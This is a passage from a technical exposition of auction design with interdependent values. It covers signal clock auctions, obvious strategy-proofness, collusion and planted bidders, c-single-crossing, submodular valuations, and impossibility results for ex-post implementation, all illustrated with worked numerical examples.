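Suppose this were false, and the seller drew Ann while m ≥ 2 bidders remained, including her. The range would then hold m + 1 ≥ 3 consecutive numbers, including q* and at least two others within two steps of it. The seller has already rejected everyone except Ann who is the best at any of these numbers, so each of the other m − 1 remaining bidders needs a number of her own farther from q*. The range would therefore need at least 1 + 2 + (m − 1) = m + 2 numbers, which is impossible because it has only m + 1.

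Ann comes last among these five or fewer bidders at least one time in five, and she then wins because the offer in step 4 is never above her value. The approximation factor, the worst-case ratio between the highest value and the expected value of the bidder who gets the item, is therefore at most 5. With 50 bidders, the bidder with the highest value still wins at least one time in five, compared with one in 50 if the seller drew a winner at random. With five bidders or fewer, a random draw gives at least as good a guarantee, so the auction's only advantage is that it brings in some money.

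Revenue has no such guarantee under the pricing rule in step 4. Suppose the last bidder is the best at both remaining numbers and values the item at 1 with a low signal and 100 with a high one. She pays 1 even if her signal is high. Gkatzelis and colleagues instead pick at random one of the numbers at which the last bidder is the best and charge her value at that number. There are at most two such numbers, so she pays her full value at least half the time. Average revenue is then at least a tenth of the highest value. The guarantee on the winner's value also weakens to a tenth of the highest value, because a bidder with a low signal refuses the higher price. In the turbine example, B faces a price of 2 or 3 when she is the last bidder left, and average revenue rises from 0.67 to 0.83.

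### When truth is obviously best

Truthful answers are an ex-post equilibrium of this auction, and they also meet a stricter standard. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asked why people make more mistakes in a sealed second-price auction than on a price clock, although with private values the best strategy is the same in both. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. If the clock shows $8, leaving earns her nothing, and staying until $10 earns her zero or more, so she can see that staying is right without thinking about her rivals. In the sealed auction, a bid of $11 might win at $5, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $10 is still the better bid, she has to notice that it would also have won at $5 against the same rival bids.

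Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, compared with any alternative, its worst result from the first point where the two differ is at least as good as the alternative's best result from that point. Li proves that these are exactly the strategies that a person can recognize as dominant without reasoning case by case. In a second paper that year, Li adapted the idea to interdependent values, where the bidder also has to assume that the others are truthful.

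Write h for everything a bidder has seen when she makes a decision, T for the truthful strategy and D for any strategy that first departs from it at that point. Truthful strategies form an obvious ex-post equilibrium if, for every bidder i and every such h and D,

min u_i(T; s) ≥ max u_i(D; s),

where u_i is her payoff when the others are truthful. The minimum and the maximum each run over all the signals the others could have, given h, and over the seller's random draws. Unlike in the ordinary ex-post condition, the two sides may involve different lists of signals, so a bidder need not match them up.

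In the clock version of the signal-discovery auction, everyone's level starts at low, and the seller raises a bidder's level to high when she wants to learn that bidder's signal. A bidder who does not accept the level leaves for good and gets zero. The proof has two cases:

- If her signal is high, the truthful answer is yes. Either the seller has already rejected her and she gets zero, or she is the last bidder and buys the item at her value with a high signal. That is exactly what it is worth to her, so she again gets zero. Saying no also gives her zero.
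- If her signal is low, the truthful answer is no, which gives her zero. If she says yes, she either gets zero as a rejected bidder or buys the item at her value with a high signal. It is worth no more than that to her, so she breaks even or loses.

In both cases, the worst payoff from telling the truth is zero, and so is the best payoff from lying. The bidder does not need to know whether the seller has rejected her.

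If the seller collects all the signals in sealed reports and runs the same steps on paper, truthful reporting is still an ex-post equilibrium but no longer an obvious one. B might report a low signal, turn out to be the last bidder and get the turbine for 2, a gain of 1. Or she might report her high signal truthfully and get nothing because the seller draws her first. The best result of lying is now better than the worst result of telling the truth, and B has to reason that her report made no difference in either case.

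The price clock also passes the test if inferred signals rise with the price, since a truthful bidder never loses money and one who stays too long never gains. But the test doesn't measure how hard it is to find the truthful response. A bidder on a price clock has to solve equations to know when to leave, while a bidder on a signal clock only has to know her own signal. How much obviousness helps in practice is also uncertain. In the experiment described in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), it added only 12 percent to what other features of the price clock explained, and this was not statistically significant.

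### Rejected bidders have nothing at stake

The proof shows that a bidder cannot gain by lying, and that a bidder with a high signal cannot lose by lying either. Once the seller has rejected a bidder, her answers cannot win her the item or make her pay anything. The last bidder has no stronger reason to be honest, because if she truthfully reports a high signal, she pays her full value for the item. A bidder who always says "low" therefore does exactly as well as an honest one, as long as the others are truthful.

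If every bidder answered "low" out of habit, C could never get the turbine, even when three signals are high and it is worth 10 to her. The first answer would lower q_max to 2. If that answer came from A or B, the seller would then reject C as a free discovery.

A small side payment can also be enough for bidders to collude. Suppose again that A and B have high signals and C has a low one, and that the seller draws A first. If A is honest, B and C both remain, and B wins half the time. If A says "low," the range becomes 0–2 and C leaves as a free discovery. C's low signal makes the range 0–1, and B is the last bidder. B truthfully says that her signal is high and pays 2 for a turbine worth 3. A's lie raises B's average gain from 0.5 to 1, so B could promise A up to 0.5 for it. If C's signal were also high, the same lie would stop her from ever winning, though she would win half the time if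 everyone were honest. Li rules out such deals by assuming that the bidders interact only in the auction, and notes that truth-telling is often no longer dominant if bidders can pay one another afterward.

A planted bidder can raise the price. Suppose the seller secretly controls C and draws her first. If C truthfully says "low," B wins half the time, at a price of 2. If C says "high," the range becomes 1–3, A leaves as a free discovery, and A's high signal narrows the range to 2–3. B then always wins the turbine but pays 3 and gains nothing. The seller's average revenue rises from 1 to 3. A rival who wanted to hurt B could do the same.

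A careless answer can cost an honest winner money, and the ex-post guarantee does not cover this loss. Suppose all three signals are low and A, whom the seller draws first, says "high" by mistake. If the seller draws C next, B is last, and the seller believes B would be the best bidder even with a low signal. B therefore gets the turbine for 2 without answering any question, although it is worth nothing to her.

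Gkatzelis and colleagues suggest hiding from bidders whether the seller is only using them for information. With a small probability, the seller runs a different auction in which everyone's level rises together and the bidder with the highest signal wins. A bidder whose level keeps rising therefore doesn't know whether she can still win, and she might miss a bargain by dropping out early. If the seller runs this second auction in one sale out of 20, the approximation factor rises by about 5 percent. The method requires that each bidder see only her own clock during the sale.

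This remedy is meant for signals with more than two levels. With only two, a bidder who has accepted the high level pays her full value if she wins, so she still has no reason to say yes. The seller would also have to charge less, at a price between the bidder's value with a low signal and her value with a high one. C could pay 9 instead of 10. If she won, an honest yes would then earn her 1 and a false one would cost her 9. Even so, honesty gives a bidder only a small chance of a gain, which may be enough to prevent careless answers but will not outweigh a bribe.

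Where the signals come from documents, a seller could also require each firm to deposit its engineer's report with a notary before the sale and to forfeit a bond if the report contradicts its answer. She should publish all the answers afterward so that the winner can check the price.

### More signal levels and several kinds of expertise

Inspectors often give ratings instead of a pass or fail. Suppose each signal is a whole number from 0 to k − 1, and each bidder's value depends only on the sum of the signals. Each answer then narrows the range of possible sums by k − 1. With three bidders and ratings of 0, 1 or 2, the sum lies between 0 and 6, and a rating of 1 from one bidder narrows the range to 1–5.

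The counting argument no longer works if the seller considers every total, because there are too many for the number of bidders. She therefore considers only totals that are k − 1 apart, with a random starting point. With ratings of 0, 1 and 2, she flips a coin to choose between the even and odd totals. If m bidders remain, at most m + 1 of these totals lie in the range, as in the version with two levels. The true total is among them with probability 1/(k − 1), so the factor becomes 5(k − 1). For ratings from 0 to 10, k is 11 and the factor is 50.

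Bidders may also have different kinds of information. For example, a geologist's high rating of a gas field might affect its value differently from a pipeline engineer's. Suppose the bidders fall into ℓ groups, and signals within a group are interchangeable. The seller picks one group at random, rejects the other bidders, asks them for their signals and runs the auction within the chosen group. The bidder with the highest value belongs to that group with probability 1/ℓ, so the factor becomes 5ℓ(k − 1) for the winner's value and 10ℓ(k − 1) for revenue.

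No ex-post incentive compatible auction can avoid a loss of this kind. Suppose two bidders each have a low or high signal. The item is worth 1 to bidder 1 if exactly one signal is high and 1.1 if both are. It is worth 1,000 to bidder 2 if both signals are high and nothing otherwise. If only bidder 2's signal is high, only bidder 1 wants the item, so an auction within a factor of α of the highest possible welfare must give it to her with probability at least 1/α. If bidder 1's signal then rises to high, her value also rises, so incentive compatibility prevents her chance of winning from falling. But bidder 2 now values the item far more, so she must also win with probability of at least about 1/α. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so α must be about 2 or more. The bound approaches 2 as the value of 1,000 is replaced with larger numbers.

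With more levels and groups, more bidders can have such a claim on the item at the same signals. One bidder can lower her group's total in k − 1 different ways, and a different bidder may be the best after each. Over ℓ groups, that gives ℓ(k − 1) claims, and the bidder who is the best at the true signals makes one more. Gkatzelis and colleagues prove in this way that no ex-post incentive compatible auction has a factor below ℓ(k − 1) + 1. (In their examples, some bidders' values stay exactly the same when their signals rise, so the allocation rule would not have to be monotone there. Letting the values rise very slightly, as in the two-bidder example, closes this gap.)

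If values depend on how many bidders in each group hold each signal, and not only on the totals, the levels a bidder moved from and to also matter. Each group has C(k, 2) = k(k − 1)/2 pairs of levels, and the lower bound becomes ℓ·C(k, 2) + 1. With one group and ratings from 0 to 10, the bound is 56.

For this general case, Gkatzelis and colleagues describe a lottery with sealed reports that matches the lower bound. A bidder has a fixed chance of winning if she is the best at the reported signals, or would be if her own signal were lower. Her chance therefore never falls as her signal rises. The number of bidders with a chance is at most the number of claims, so the chances never add up to more than 1. When only the totals matter, there are fewer claims, so the same lottery can give each bidder a larger chance and also match the lower bound of ℓ(k − 1) + 1.

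| Values depend on | Lowest possible factor, reached by the lottery | Factor of the signal clock | Factor of the signal clock for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of high signals | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Total rating in each group | ℓ(k − 1) + 1 | 5ℓ(k − 1) | 10ℓ(k − 1) |
| Number of bidders in each group with each signal | ℓ·C(k, 2) + 1 | None | None |

With two signal levels, the lottery gives a ½ chance to the bidder who is best at the reported number of high signals, and another ½ to the bidder who is best at one fewer, if her own signal is high. In the turbine example, B is both, so she wins half the time at a price of 2, and the expected value is 1.5 instead of 1. The clock has an obvious equilibrium but a weaker guarantee, 5 instead of 2. The lottery is the better choice for professional bidders who will believe a proof. The clock suits bidders who would not trust a sealed report with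 a complicated formula behind it, as long as they have no reason to help or harm one another.

The guarantees are also of little use when there are few bidders. Giving the item to a random bidder always has a factor of at most n, so the clock's guarantee is better only when there are more than 5ℓ(k − 1) bidders. With two groups and ratings from 0 to 3, this threshold is 30 bidders.

Two bidders who each give extra weight to their own signal cannot belong to the same group, because their signals are not interchangeable for either of them. An example is v_1(s) = s_1 + ½s_2 and v_2(s) = s_2 + ½s_1. If all n bidders weight their own signals more heavily, there are n groups of one, and the clock's guarantee is worse than that of a random draw. The clock is therefore best when all bidders judge quality in the same way but need the item to different degrees, and the seller knows those needs.

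### Work since 2021

Few papers have followed up the signal clock directly. *Designing and analyzing clock auctions* (Schoepflin, 2023), a dissertation by one of the signal clock's four inventors, includes clocks for interdependent values and studies their worst-case and average performance. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) deals with price clocks for private values, where the seller may raise each bidder's price as she likes. It is then obviously dominant for a bidder to stay in while the price is no higher than their value. A signal clock cannot guarantee this with interdependent values. Loiseau and colleagues' 2026 review of work on interdependent values mentions no clock papers other than these 2021 and 2022 ones.

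Their results offer an alternative for small sales. If the seller can make a table of every bidder's value for every list of signals, a computer can find the truthful lottery with the lowest possible factor for those values, in time polynomial in the table's size. That factor may be much lower than the worst-case factor. With two signal levels, the table has 10,240 entries for 10 bidders but more than 32 billion for 30.

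*Optimal Stopping with Interdependent Values* (Mauras, Mohan and Reiffenhäuser, 2024) keeps the idea of learning from one bidder at a time, but the bidders arrive in random order and the seller has to accept or reject each one on the spot. An ex-post incentive compatible rule achieves a factor of 4e, about 10.9, with any number of signal levels and without groups. This holds even when a bidder's value depends on signals that arrive after hers, as it would for someone who buys a painting to resell it. In that case, the winner learns the price only after everyone has arrived.

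The rule requires values to be subadditive over signals. This means that if the signals are split into two groups, the item's value with all of them is at most the sum of its values with each group alone, where the missing signals are set to zero. Firm C's value in the turbine example violates this condition, because it is 10 with three high signals and zero with only two. The signal clock does not need the condition, so it can handle items that are valuable only if every signal is high.

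Random order matters too, as Mauras and colleagues show. If an adversary chooses the order and values depend on later signals, the factor grows in proportion to the number of bidders under any rule, even if the seller knows how the signals are distributed. *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (Feldman, Mauras and colleagues, 2025) extends the random-order result to several different items. It again reaches a factor of 4e with truthful bidders who each want one item, if each value is also the sum of a part that depends on the bidder's own signal and a part that depends on the others' signals.

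## When a bidder's signal matters more to a rival

The signal clock doesn't require single crossing, but it needs groups of bidders whose signals are interchangeable. Often one bidder's information matters more to a rival than to herself. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* takes an example from Dasgupta and Maskin. Oil sells at 4 a unit. Firm 1 has a fixed cost of 1 and then pays 2 for each unit it produces, while firm 2 has a fixed cost of 2 and then pays 1. Only firm 1 has tested the tract, and it expects to find s_1 units, so the tract is worth 2s_1 − 1 to firm 1 and 3s_1 − 2 to firm 2. The tract should go to firm 1 if s_1 is below 1 and to firm 2 if s_1 is above 1, so firm 1 should lose the tract when its own test result is good enough.

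An expert can create the same problem with information that matters equally to everyone. *Second Best Efficiency and the English Auction* (Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci, 2009) describes the sale of a painting that only one bidder, an art dealer, can authenticate. Suppose each bidder values the enjoyment of owning the painting at between 10 and 20, and an original is worth 50 more to all of them. If the dealer's enjoyment is worth 20 and she knows the painting is a fake, she should beat a rival whose enjoyment is worth 15. If her enjoyment is worth only 10 and she knows the painting is an original, she should lose to the same rival, because it is worth 60 to her and 65 to the rival. She should therefore go from winning to losing even though her value has risen from 20 to 60.

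### Why no payment keeps Bob honest

A simple example of the conflict is the country house of Loiseau and colleagues, which is worth 100 to Alice if it is sound and 1 if it is not. Suppose Bob, who alone knows its condition, could reuse part of a sound house, so that it is worth 11 to him if sound and 10 if unsound. An efficient seller gives the house to Alice if it is sound and to Bob if it is not.

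Let p be Bob's payment when he reports that the house is unsound and gets it, and q his payment when he reports that it is sound and Alice gets it. The seller may pay him for good news, in which case q is negative. Bob has to prefer the truth in both cases:

- If the house is unsound, 10 − p ≥ −q, so p − q ≤ 10.
- If the house is sound, −q ≥ 11 − p, so p − q ≥ 11.

If Bob gets the house only when he reports it unsound, no payments make him report truthfully in both cases. Suppose the seller charges him 10 for an unsound house and pays him 1 for reporting a sound one. He no longer gains by calling a sound house unsound, but he can now collect the 1 by calling an unsound house sound. Bayesian incentive compatibility is no easier to achieve here, because Alice has no signal for Bob to be uncertain about.

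When the house was worth exactly 10 to Bob either way, the second condition was p − q ≥ 10, so a price of 10 worked. The efficient rule fails here only because Bob's value rises with Alice's.

### The seller's options

Bob's chance of winning must be at least as high for a sound house as for an unsound one. That leaves the seller with these main choices:

| Rule | Winner's value if unsound | Winner's value if sound | Approximation factor |
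|---|---|---|---|
| Always sell to Bob | 10 | 11 | 9.1 |
| Always sell to Alice | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Flip a fair coin | 5.5 | 55.5 | 1.8 |

The coin flip needs no reports at all. Bob pays 10 if he wins and Alice pays 1, and neither can lose money.

A slightly unfair coin does a little better. For two bidders, Loiseau and colleagues derive the lowest factor that any truthful lottery can reach. Suppose Alice's value is a fraction u of Bob's when the house is unsound, and Bob's value is a fraction v of Alice's when it is sound. The lowest factor is then

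(2 − u − v) / (1 − uv).

Here u is 0.1 and v is 0.11, so the factor is 1.81. The seller achieves it by selling to Bob with probability 0.503. As u and v approach zero, the factor approaches 2, which is also the fair coin's worst case with two bidders.

These factors describe the worst case, and a seller with even a rough idea of the odds may do better by ignoring them. If the house is sound with probability ½, always selling to Alice yields an average value of 50.5, compared with 30.5 for the coin flip and 55 for the efficient rule. Always selling to Alice is better than always selling to Bob whenever the probability of a sound house exceeds 9/98, or about 9 percent. An independent survey would replace Bob's signal and make the efficient rule possible, so at even odds it is worth up to 55 − 50.5 = 4.5.

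### What a price clock does

A price clock with two bidders can lead to the better fixed choice without the seller's help. Bob knows his own value and stays until 10 or 11. Alice cannot win the house only when it is sound, because if she stays past 10 she also wins it when it is unsound. Staying to the end gains her 89 if the house is sound and loses her 9 if it is not, so it is profitable on average exactly when the probability that the house is sound exceeds 9/98. This is also the cut-off for the better fixed choice, because Alice pays Bob's value and her gain therefore equals the improvement in the winner's value.

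Hernando-Veciana and Michelucci prove a general version for independent signals and values that are sums of separate effects of each signal. With two bidders, the English auction has an equilibrium that achieves the highest average value of any Bayesian incentive compatible auction that always sells. It is not an ex-post equilibrium, because Alice would regret staying in if the house proved unsound.

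The result can fail with a third bidder. Suppose Carol also stays in, and an unsound house is worth 3 to her. When Bob leaves at 10, Alice and Carol both learn that the house is unsound and try to leave immediately. The tie-breaking rule may then select Alice, who values the house at only 1.

A clock auction can also be ex-post incentive compatible and still always give the item to the bidder who values it less. Suppose v_i = s_i + 2s_j, with independent signals uniform between 0 and 1. If each bidder leaves at three times her signal, the winner gains s_i − s_j, which is never negative, and neither bidder has any regrets. But the bidder with the lower signal has the higher value. At signals of 0.9 and 0.3, the item is worth 1.5 to the winner and 2.1 to the loser. The winner's value averages 1.33, against 1.5 for a winner drawn at random. Other equilibria of the clock auction reach 1.5, such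 as one where bidder 1 always stays to a price of 3 and bidder 2 leaves at zero, but the seller cannot tell the bidders which equilibrium to play.

### Limiting how much more a signal matters to a rival

With no restriction on values, a seller can do no better in the worst case than to pick one of the n bidders at random. Suppose the item is worth 1 to a bidder if all the other bidders' signals are high, and almost nothing otherwise. When every signal is high, some bidder wins with probability at most 1/n. If only her signal drops to low, she still values the item at 1, while the others value it at almost nothing. By monotonicity, her chance of winning is still at most 1/n.

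The four computer scientists behind *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* therefore relaxed single crossing by a fixed amount. Values are c-single-crossing if, for every bidder i and every rival j,

c·∂v_i/∂s_i ≥ ∂v_j/∂s_i.

Ordinary single crossing is the case c = 1. In the oil example, each additional unit found raises firm 2's value by 3 and firm 1's by 2, so c = 1.5.

For two bidders with signals in steps, this condition allows a truthful rule without lotteries:

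1. Start with both signals at their lowest and give the item to the bidder with the higher value.
2. Let her keep it at every higher signal of her own.
3. Raise the other bidder's signal by one step and repeat, starting from the new pair of signals.

The second step makes the rule monotone and ensures that the loser's value is at most c times the winner's. The winner had the higher value at some lower signal of her own, and if her value has risen by d from there, her rival's has risen by at most cd. In the oil example, firm 1 wins small tracts, so monotonicity requires that it also win large ones. At five units, the tract is worth 9 to firm 1 and 13 to firm 2, a ratio of 1.44.

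No rule without a lottery can guarantee a better factor than c. Suppose two bidders each have a low or high signal. If exactly one signal is high, the item is worth 1 to the bidder with the high signal and 3 to the other. If both are high, it is worth 4 to each, and if both are low, it is worth nothing to either. Here c is 3, so a seller who wants a factor below 3 must give the item to the bidder with the low signal whenever the signals differ. A bidder who wins with a low signal must still win if her own signal rises to high. Both bidders would therefore have to win when both signals are high, which is impossible with one item.

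For particular values, c can badly overstate the loss. In the Alice and Bob example, c is 99, but always selling to Bob has a factor of 9.1. Loiseau and colleagues give an exact test for two bidders. A factor cannot be achieved only if there are two lists of signals at which achieving it requires different winners but monotonicity requires the same one.

The factor of c also holds for any number of bidders with two signal levels each. In general, the rule in *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* has a factor of (n − 1)c. It adds bidders one at a time, keeping the signals of those not yet added at their lowest level, and switches to the newcomer when the current winner's value is too far below hers. Each newcomer adds c to the factor because her signal raises anyone else's value by at most c times as much as it raises her own. With ten bidders, even the oil example's c of 1.5 gives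 a factor of 13.5, which is worse than the factor of 10 from a random draw.

### Signals that matter less when others are high

A different restriction removes the dependence on the number of bidders. Values are submodular over signals if a rise in one signal adds less to a value when the other signals are higher. Formally, for every bidder i, every signal s_j, every increase δ, and any other signals s_−j and s'_−j with s_−j no higher than s'_−j,

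v_i(s_j + δ, s_−j) − v_i(s_j, s_−j) ≥ v_i(s_j + δ, s'_−j) − v_i(s_j, s'_−j).

A tract's value might show diminishing returns to favorable surveys, with the first adding a great deal and the fifth very little. Any value that is a sum of separate effects, such as s_i + ½s_j, also satisfies the diminishing-returns condition. The value of a machine that is worth buying only if every inspector approves it violates this condition.

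This condition does not help a seller who won't use lotteries. Alice's and Bob's values satisfy it because only Bob has a signal, but the factor still grows without limit as Alice's value for a sound house rises and her value for an unsound one falls.

When lotteries are allowed, *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* gives a random sampling auction with a factor of 4 for any number of bidders. The auction makes each bidder a possible winner or a certain loser with equal probability. It estimates each possible winner's value from her own signal and the certain losers' signals, setting the other possible winners' signals to their lowest level, and the highest estimate wins. A possible winner's report affects only her own estimate, so reporting a higher signal can never make a rival win. Bidders would have no reason to lie even if they saw the group assignments beforehand.

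The factor of 4 comes from pairing each split with its mirror image:

1. Take the bidder with the highest value and divide the others into groups S and T. Write v(S) for her value with T's signals at their lowest, v(T) for the reverse, and v for her true value.
2. By submodularity, S's signals add at least as much to her value without T's signals as with them. So v(S) is at least v − v(T), and v(S) + v(T) ≥ v.
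3. The two splits are equally likely, so her estimate averages at least half her true value.
4. She is a possible winner half the time, which leaves a quarter. The winner's estimate is at least as high as hers, and the winner's true value is at least as high as the estimate.

If a signal can matter up to d times as much when the other signals are high as when they are low, the same auction has an approximation factor of 2(d + 1).

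Lu, Sun and Zhou (2022), in *Better Approximation for Interdependent SOS Valuations*, lowered the factor from 4 to 3.315. Random sampling does better when the second-highest value is close to the highest, because a good substitute remains if the best bidder lands among the losers. They combined it with a rule that does well in the opposite case. Let M be the highest value and M_−i the highest value among bidders other than i, computed with i's signal at its lowest. Bidder i wins with probability

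½(1 − M_−i / M).

If the house is sound, Bob wins with probability 0.495 and Alice with probability 0.445, and the house stays unsold with probability 0.06. A higher report by Bob raises M but does not change M_−i, so his chance of winning never falls. The best bidder's chance is at most ½. Submodularity limits the others' combined chance to ½, because removing each signal in turn lowers the highest value by amounts that add up to no more than that value.

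The combined auction uses this rule about 21 percent of the time. Otherwise it uses random sampling, where each bidder has a 0.54 probability of being excluded from winning. The seller still needs at least four bidders to gain anything in the worst case, because a random draw among three bidders has a factor of 3.

When each bidder's signal has only two levels, low and high, a factor of 2 is achievable and is the best possible. *Auctions with Interdependence and SOS* (Amer and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) achieves it with a mechanism in which each bidder wins with probability 0 or ½. The mechanism goes through the possible combinations of signals, starting with those that have the fewest high signals. For each combination, it looks for two bidders with high signals whose values add up to at least the highest value, and each of them wins with probability ½. If there is no such pair, the bidder with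 the highest value wins with probability ½. A bidder who wins with probability ½ when her signal is low keeps that probability if only her signal changes to high.

Two bidders may already hold the whole chance of winning at a list, leaving none for anyone else. Their values are still enough. Each of them had the highest value at the earlier list where her own signal was low. By submodularity, a third bidder's value is at most the sum of his values at those two earlier lists, so it is at most the sum of theirs. The drawback is that the number of lists doubles with each added bidder.

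### Computing the best rule

A seller whose values fit none of these conditions can still compute the best truthful lottery for her own table of values. Loiseau and colleagues write the search as a linear program, an optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. The unknowns are each bidder's chances of winning at each list of signals. The chances at a list must add up to 1, and no bidder's chance may fall as her value rises with her own signal. The program maximizes the share of the highest value that the seller secures at every list. The seller can always run the resulting lottery as a random choice among truthful auctions without lotteries when there are two bidders or two signal levels, but not always when there are three or more of each.

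Finding the best rule without a lottery is easy for two bidders or two signal levels, but NP-hard for four bidders with many levels, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. It is NP-hard even to distinguish a table that allows a perfectly efficient rule from one whose best factor exceeds 100. The difficulty arises when several bidders tie for the highest value at many lists. Choosing one of them at one list forces her to win at others, which rules out her rivals there. These constraints form chains that can encode a hard logic puzzle. The case of three bidders remains open.

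The table's size may be the larger obstacle. With 10 bidders and 11 signal levels, the table covers about 26 billion lists of signals. A seller needs the winner at only one list, but Loiseau and colleagues prove that finding that winner can require looking up a number of values proportional to the size of the table. Suppose two bidders tie at every list except one, where bidder 2's value is tiny. If, at that list, bidder 1's signal is lower and bidder 2's is higher than in the actual reports, bidder 1 must win at both lists. The seller cannot know this until she finds the exception. Random sampling avoids this search by picking the winner from one estimate per possible winner.

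### Buying instead of selling

A coin flip gives far less protection to a buyer who wants to hire the contractor with the lowest cost. Suppose Alice and Bob compete to renovate the house, and Bob privately knows whether it is sound. The job costs Alice 1 if the house is sound and 100 if it is not. Bob would rebuild from scratch at a cost of 10, or 9 if the house is sound and he can reuse part of it. The buyer should therefore hire Alice if the house is sound and Bob if it is not. Suppose she pays Bob p when he reports an unsound house and gets the job, and q when he reports a sound house and does not. Bob will report honestly only if p − q is at least 10 when the house is unsound and at most 9 when it is sound, so no choice of p and q makes him honest in both cases.

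Choosing the contractor by coin flip costs 55 on average for an unsound house, where Bob's cost is 10, and 5 for a sound one, where Alice's cost is 1. The expected cost is therefore up to 5.5 times the lowest cost, and the best lottery reduces this factor only to 5.24. Lotteries can do much worse in procurement than in a sale, because a half chance of the wrong contractor can raise the expected cost to many times the lowest, whereas a half chance of the right buyer secures at least half the highest value. If a wrong choice multiplies the cost by R whether or not the house is sound, the formulas of Loiseau and colleagues give the best lottery a factor of (R + 1)/2. In a sale where a wrong choice divides the value by R, the factor is 2R/(R + 1). For R = 100, the factor is 50.5 in procurement and 1.98 in a sale.

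A buyer in this position does better to estimate the odds or get the information herself than to use the coin flip. If the house is sound with probability ½, always hiring Bob costs 9.5 on average, compared with 30 for the coin flip. An independent survey would lower the average to 5.5 before the surveyor's fee, so she would gain from hiring a surveyor who charges less than 4.

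## When one number cannot carry the information, or the seller does not know the value functions

The auctions described so far assume that each bidder's information fits into a single number and that somebody other than the bidder knows how signals turn into values. Either assumption can fail. McLean and Postlewaite (2013), in *Implementation with Interdependent Valuations*, describe an oil firm that has private information about how much oil a field holds, the oil's chemistry, the capacity of its own refinery and demand in its own market. Rivals would want to know about the oil but would care much less about the firm's refinery and market.

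### Two firms that bid alike and should be treated differently

Dasgupta and Maskin give an example with two firms bidding for one oil tract. Firm 1 has tested the eastern half and expects q_1 units of oil there, and firm 2 expects q_2 units in the western half. Firm i also knows its own fixed drilling cost, c_i. Oil sells at 1 a unit, so the tract is worth q_1 + q_2 − c_i to firm i. Suppose firm 2 expects 30 units and has a cost of 15.

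| Firm 1's oil estimate and cost | Value to firm 1 | Value to firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 40 and 20 | 50 | 55 |

Firm 1 should win in the first case and lose in the second. But the tract is worth 50 to it in both cases, and the two values would be equal whatever firm 2 had found, so firm 1 has no reason to act differently. In a truthful auction without lotteries, the price firm 1 faces cannot depend on its own report, so an efficient auction would need a price of exactly 50, which leaves firm 1 indifferent between winning and losing. If firm 1's oil estimates were 31 and 41 instead, the same argument would require a price of exactly 51, and the price cannot be both.

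Relaxing the standard to Bayesian truthfulness does not help when signals are independent. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that no efficient Bayesian incentive compatible auction exists in examples of this kind, even if a rival's information has only a tiny effect on a bidder's value. But the loss is also tiny in that case. If each value is the bidder's own part plus b times the rival's estimate, with estimates between 0 and 1, selling to the bidder with the larger own part loses at most b in value compared with the efficient allocation.

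That rule also works in the oil example, where the own part is q_i − c_i. The firm with the larger own part wins and pays the loser's own part plus the loser's oil estimate. Firm 1 wins in both cases, pays 15 + 30 = 45 and gains 5. The winner's gain is always the difference between the two own parts, so neither firm regrets an honest report. The auction is ex-post incentive compatible, but in the second case it gives the tract to a firm that values it at 50 even though the other values it at 55.

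### Why most truthful rules ignore the reports

The oil example allows a useful auction only because one unit of oil always offsets one unit of cost, whatever the rival knows. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that such cases are exceptional. When signals have several parts, values are interdependent and participants can pay money, the only deterministic rules that are ex-post implementable in generic settings are constant, meaning the outcome is the same whatever anyone reports. "Generic" means that the exceptions depend on exact relations between the value functions, which a slight change would destroy.

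The sale of a painting to one of two bidders shows how the proof works. Bidder i gets enjoyment p_i from owning the painting. One bidder has examined the canvas and the other the signature, and c_i is the probability that the part bidder i examined is genuine. If both parts are genuine, the painting is worth 1 more to either bidder, so bidder i's expected value is v_i = p_i + c_1c_2. The numbers p_1, p_2, c_1 and c_2 all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller always sells the painting, and the bidders' reports affect who wins.

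1. Each bidder faces a price that depends only on the other's report. Where the winner switches from one bidder to the other, both must be exactly indifferent.
2. At such a point, raise c_1 by a small amount e and lower p_1 by c_2·e. Bidder 1's value has not changed. The rate at which one part of her signal substitutes for the other is c_2.
3. Bidder 2's value has risen by c_2·e, so his price must rise by the same amount to keep him indifferent.
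4. Let his price change by A for each unit of p_1 and by B for each unit of c_1. Then B − c_2A = c_2. This has to hold for a whole range of c_2, with p_2 adjusted to keep the bidders at the switching point, but A and B cannot depend on bidder 2's own signal. The only solution is A = −1 and B = 0.
5. Bidder 2's price therefore falls when bidder 1 enjoys the painting more, which helps him win. Truthfulness requires the opposite, because a higher p_1 raises bidder 1's value and must not make her lose.

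In the general case, the proof shows that a rule can respond to reports only if certain rates of substitution are equal for all participants. This condition gives a system of differential equations that generic value functions do not satisfy. The sketch assumes that prices vary smoothly, but in the painting example the impossibility also holds when prices jump.

### Keeping the item when the values are close

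The theorem assumes that at least two participants care about the choice between any two outcomes. That is reasonable for a public project, but not for an auction in which the seller may keep the item, because only bidder 2 cares whether the item goes to bidder 2 or stays with the seller. *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* (Bikhchandani, 2006) uses the other bidders' indifference to construct an ex-post incentive compatible auction whose outcome depends on the reports.

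For each bidder, the seller holds the rivals' reports fixed and groups the bidder's possible signals by the value they give her. Within each group, he finds the highest value that any rival could have. The bidder's price is her value in the group where it equals this highest rival value, and she wins if her value is above the price. This requires single crossing for every part of the signal, which means that raising any part raises the bidder's own value at least as much as a rival's.

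In the painting example, bidder 1 wins if her value exceeds p_2 + c_2, which is what the painting would be worth to bidder 2 if bidder 1 were certain that her part was genuine. Bidder 2's price is p_1 + c_1. Let bidder 1's enjoyment be 0.9 and her probability 0.5, and let bidder 2's probability be 0.6:

- If bidder 2's enjoyment is 0.2, the values are 1.2 and 0.5. Bidder 1 wins, pays 0.8 and gains 0.4.
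- If it is 0.7, the values are 1.2 and 1.0. The prices are 1.3 and 1.4, so nobody buys.

Whenever the painting sells, it goes to the bidder who values it more, but it may not sell when the two values are close. Because of this gap, there is no point at which the item passes directly from one bidder to the other, so the theorem does not rule out the auction.

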